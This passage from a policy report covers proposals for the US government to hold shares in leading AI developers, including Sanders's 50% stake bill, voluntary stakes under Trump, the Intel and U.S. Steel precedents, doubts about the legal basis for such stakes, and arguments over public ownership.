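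The fund would also have power over how the companies are run. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from lists supplied by congressional leaders, would vote its shares and put as many representatives as possible on each company's board. These directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The fund would hold half the votes, so the other shareholders could block it only if they all voted together, which shareholders in a large company rarely do.

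The bill requires companies to issue new shares of every class in proportion. Anthropic would therefore presumably have to give the fund a second Class F share, which would reduce the founders' 50.1% of the votes on key matters to about 25%. As in the Rumasa case, the fund would also gain influence over foreign subsidiaries without seizing anything abroad.

The plan would still affect staff and investors. An engineer with $2 million in Larkfield shares would keep the same number of shares, but they would be worth about $1 million. Whenever Larkfield gave new shares to employees or sold them to investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number, so the fund's half would never shrink. A new investor's 9% stake would come entirely from the private owners' half.

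The engineer could not avoid the tax by moving to OpenAI or Google, because it would apply there too. This is an advantage over Hallard's scenario, in which the government takes a single company. But the tax would give ambitious researchers a good reason to join a small start-up or a foreign developer.

Calling the transfer a tax is also an attempt to avoid the compensation that the government must pay when it takes property. Owners would certainly challenge the bill in court if it became law, but it has little chance of doing so while President Trump can veto it.

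### Stakes by agreement

Trump likes part of the idea, and in June 2026 he said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics, according to a column by Mike Dolan of Reuters. The column also cited a report by the news site NOTUS that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about voluntarily giving the government shares. Altman had been promoting the idea to the administration for a year, and Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1 to 5%.

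Trump told TIME in an interview published on 1 October that he would not nationalise the leading developers. Asked why he did not take shares in them, as he had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

The government's existing deals vary widely in how much control they give it.

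| Deal or proposal | What the government gives | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | Up to $8.9 billion | About 10% of the shares |
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | Approval of a foreign takeover | A golden share with a veto over some decisions |
| OpenAI's proposal, 2026 | Apparently nothing | 5% of each leading developer |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | Nothing | 50% of the shares and seats on the board |

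The US government has no director on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The deal was not entirely voluntary, because Trump had called for the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign only days before asking him for the shares. By June 2026 Intel's share price had risen fivefold, which Trump treats as proof that such deals work, although many other things affect a chipmaker's share price.

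Buying 5% of Anthropic would cost roughly $55 billion to $90 billion at the values implied by its first day on the stock market. By February 2026, the government had committed only about $10 billion to all its equity deals combined, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. This explains why OpenAI's proposal involves companies giving shares away. The Miami Herald reported that it was unclear how the government would acquire them.

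By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was known to have given or sold the government any shares. Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia instead, shortly after the White House helped its chief executive, Jensen Huang, get his job back. The government evidently did not need shares to influence who ran Nvidia. On 3 December, officials met the signatories of the White House's voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for independent board committees to be reviewing their compliance by the end of January. The White House's account of the meeting does not mention shares.

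### Doubts about the law

The administration has taken most of its stakes without asking Congress. In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Harvard law student Benjamin Press (2026) concludes that the Pentagon's stakes were probably unlawful. He points out that the Pentagon bought shares even though the White House had asked Congress for the power to take equity stakes in 2025 and did not get it.

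Officials have mentioned the Defense Production Act as a possible basis for government stakes in companies. Its Title III lets the president "make provision" for purchases and for developing production. Press reads this as a power to make contracts, loans and grants, partly because the lapsed Title II dealt separately with taking property. Title III also normally requires Congress to authorise in advance spending above $50 million, and all the stakes he examined exceed that amount.

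Few people can challenge these deals in court, and the companies that receive the money have no reason to. But in January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris, which also sells it rocket motors. A competitor that lost a contract to L3Harris could argue that the Pentagon had a financial interest in choosing a company it had invested in. If the Pentagon owned 5% of OpenAI and kept buying its models, Google might be able to make the same argument.

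A court could then cancel the stake, which would worry investors more than the stake itself. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would reduce that risk by giving one Pentagon office explicit authority to buy shares, with limits on the amounts and industries. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to investigate the existing stakes.

### Arguments over public ownership

Supporters of a small public stake want Americans to share in the profits from AI. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) adds that a stake could make AI companies more popular and protect them from harsher treatment later. He warns, however, that a government may hesitate to punish a company it partly owns. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give officials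 a strong incentive to help it grow. Kalash would therefore put the shares in a separate fund with limited or no voting rights. This would protect the company's independence, but it would not help a government that wanted control of the model.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer objects to the government owning even a small stake in an AI developer. He argues that competition reveals which technologies and business models work, and that public ownership would let officials decide instead. He thinks broad taxes or general regulations could address the same concerns. His argument is strong against a single state-run developer, which would have little reason to take a risk on an unusual idea. It is weaker against a passive 5% stake, though the pressure on Intel's chief executive before the company's deal with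 the government suggests that such a stake may not stay passive.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders take almost the opposite view in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that the two companies may never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train and free alternatives soon catch up. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Congress would oversee the work, and the models would serve the public instead of shareholders.

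If a government cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels and let anyone who objected go elsewhere, a healthy company would probably see the departures Hallard predicts. After a crash, though, the remaining private developers might not be hiring, and the staff's shares would already be worthless. The government could also buy the company cheaply, and bankruptcy would let it escape some of the contracts for computing power. Anthropic's stock market value of more than $1 trillion makes such a collapse look unlikely soon, but a government could most easily keep both the company and its staff after one.
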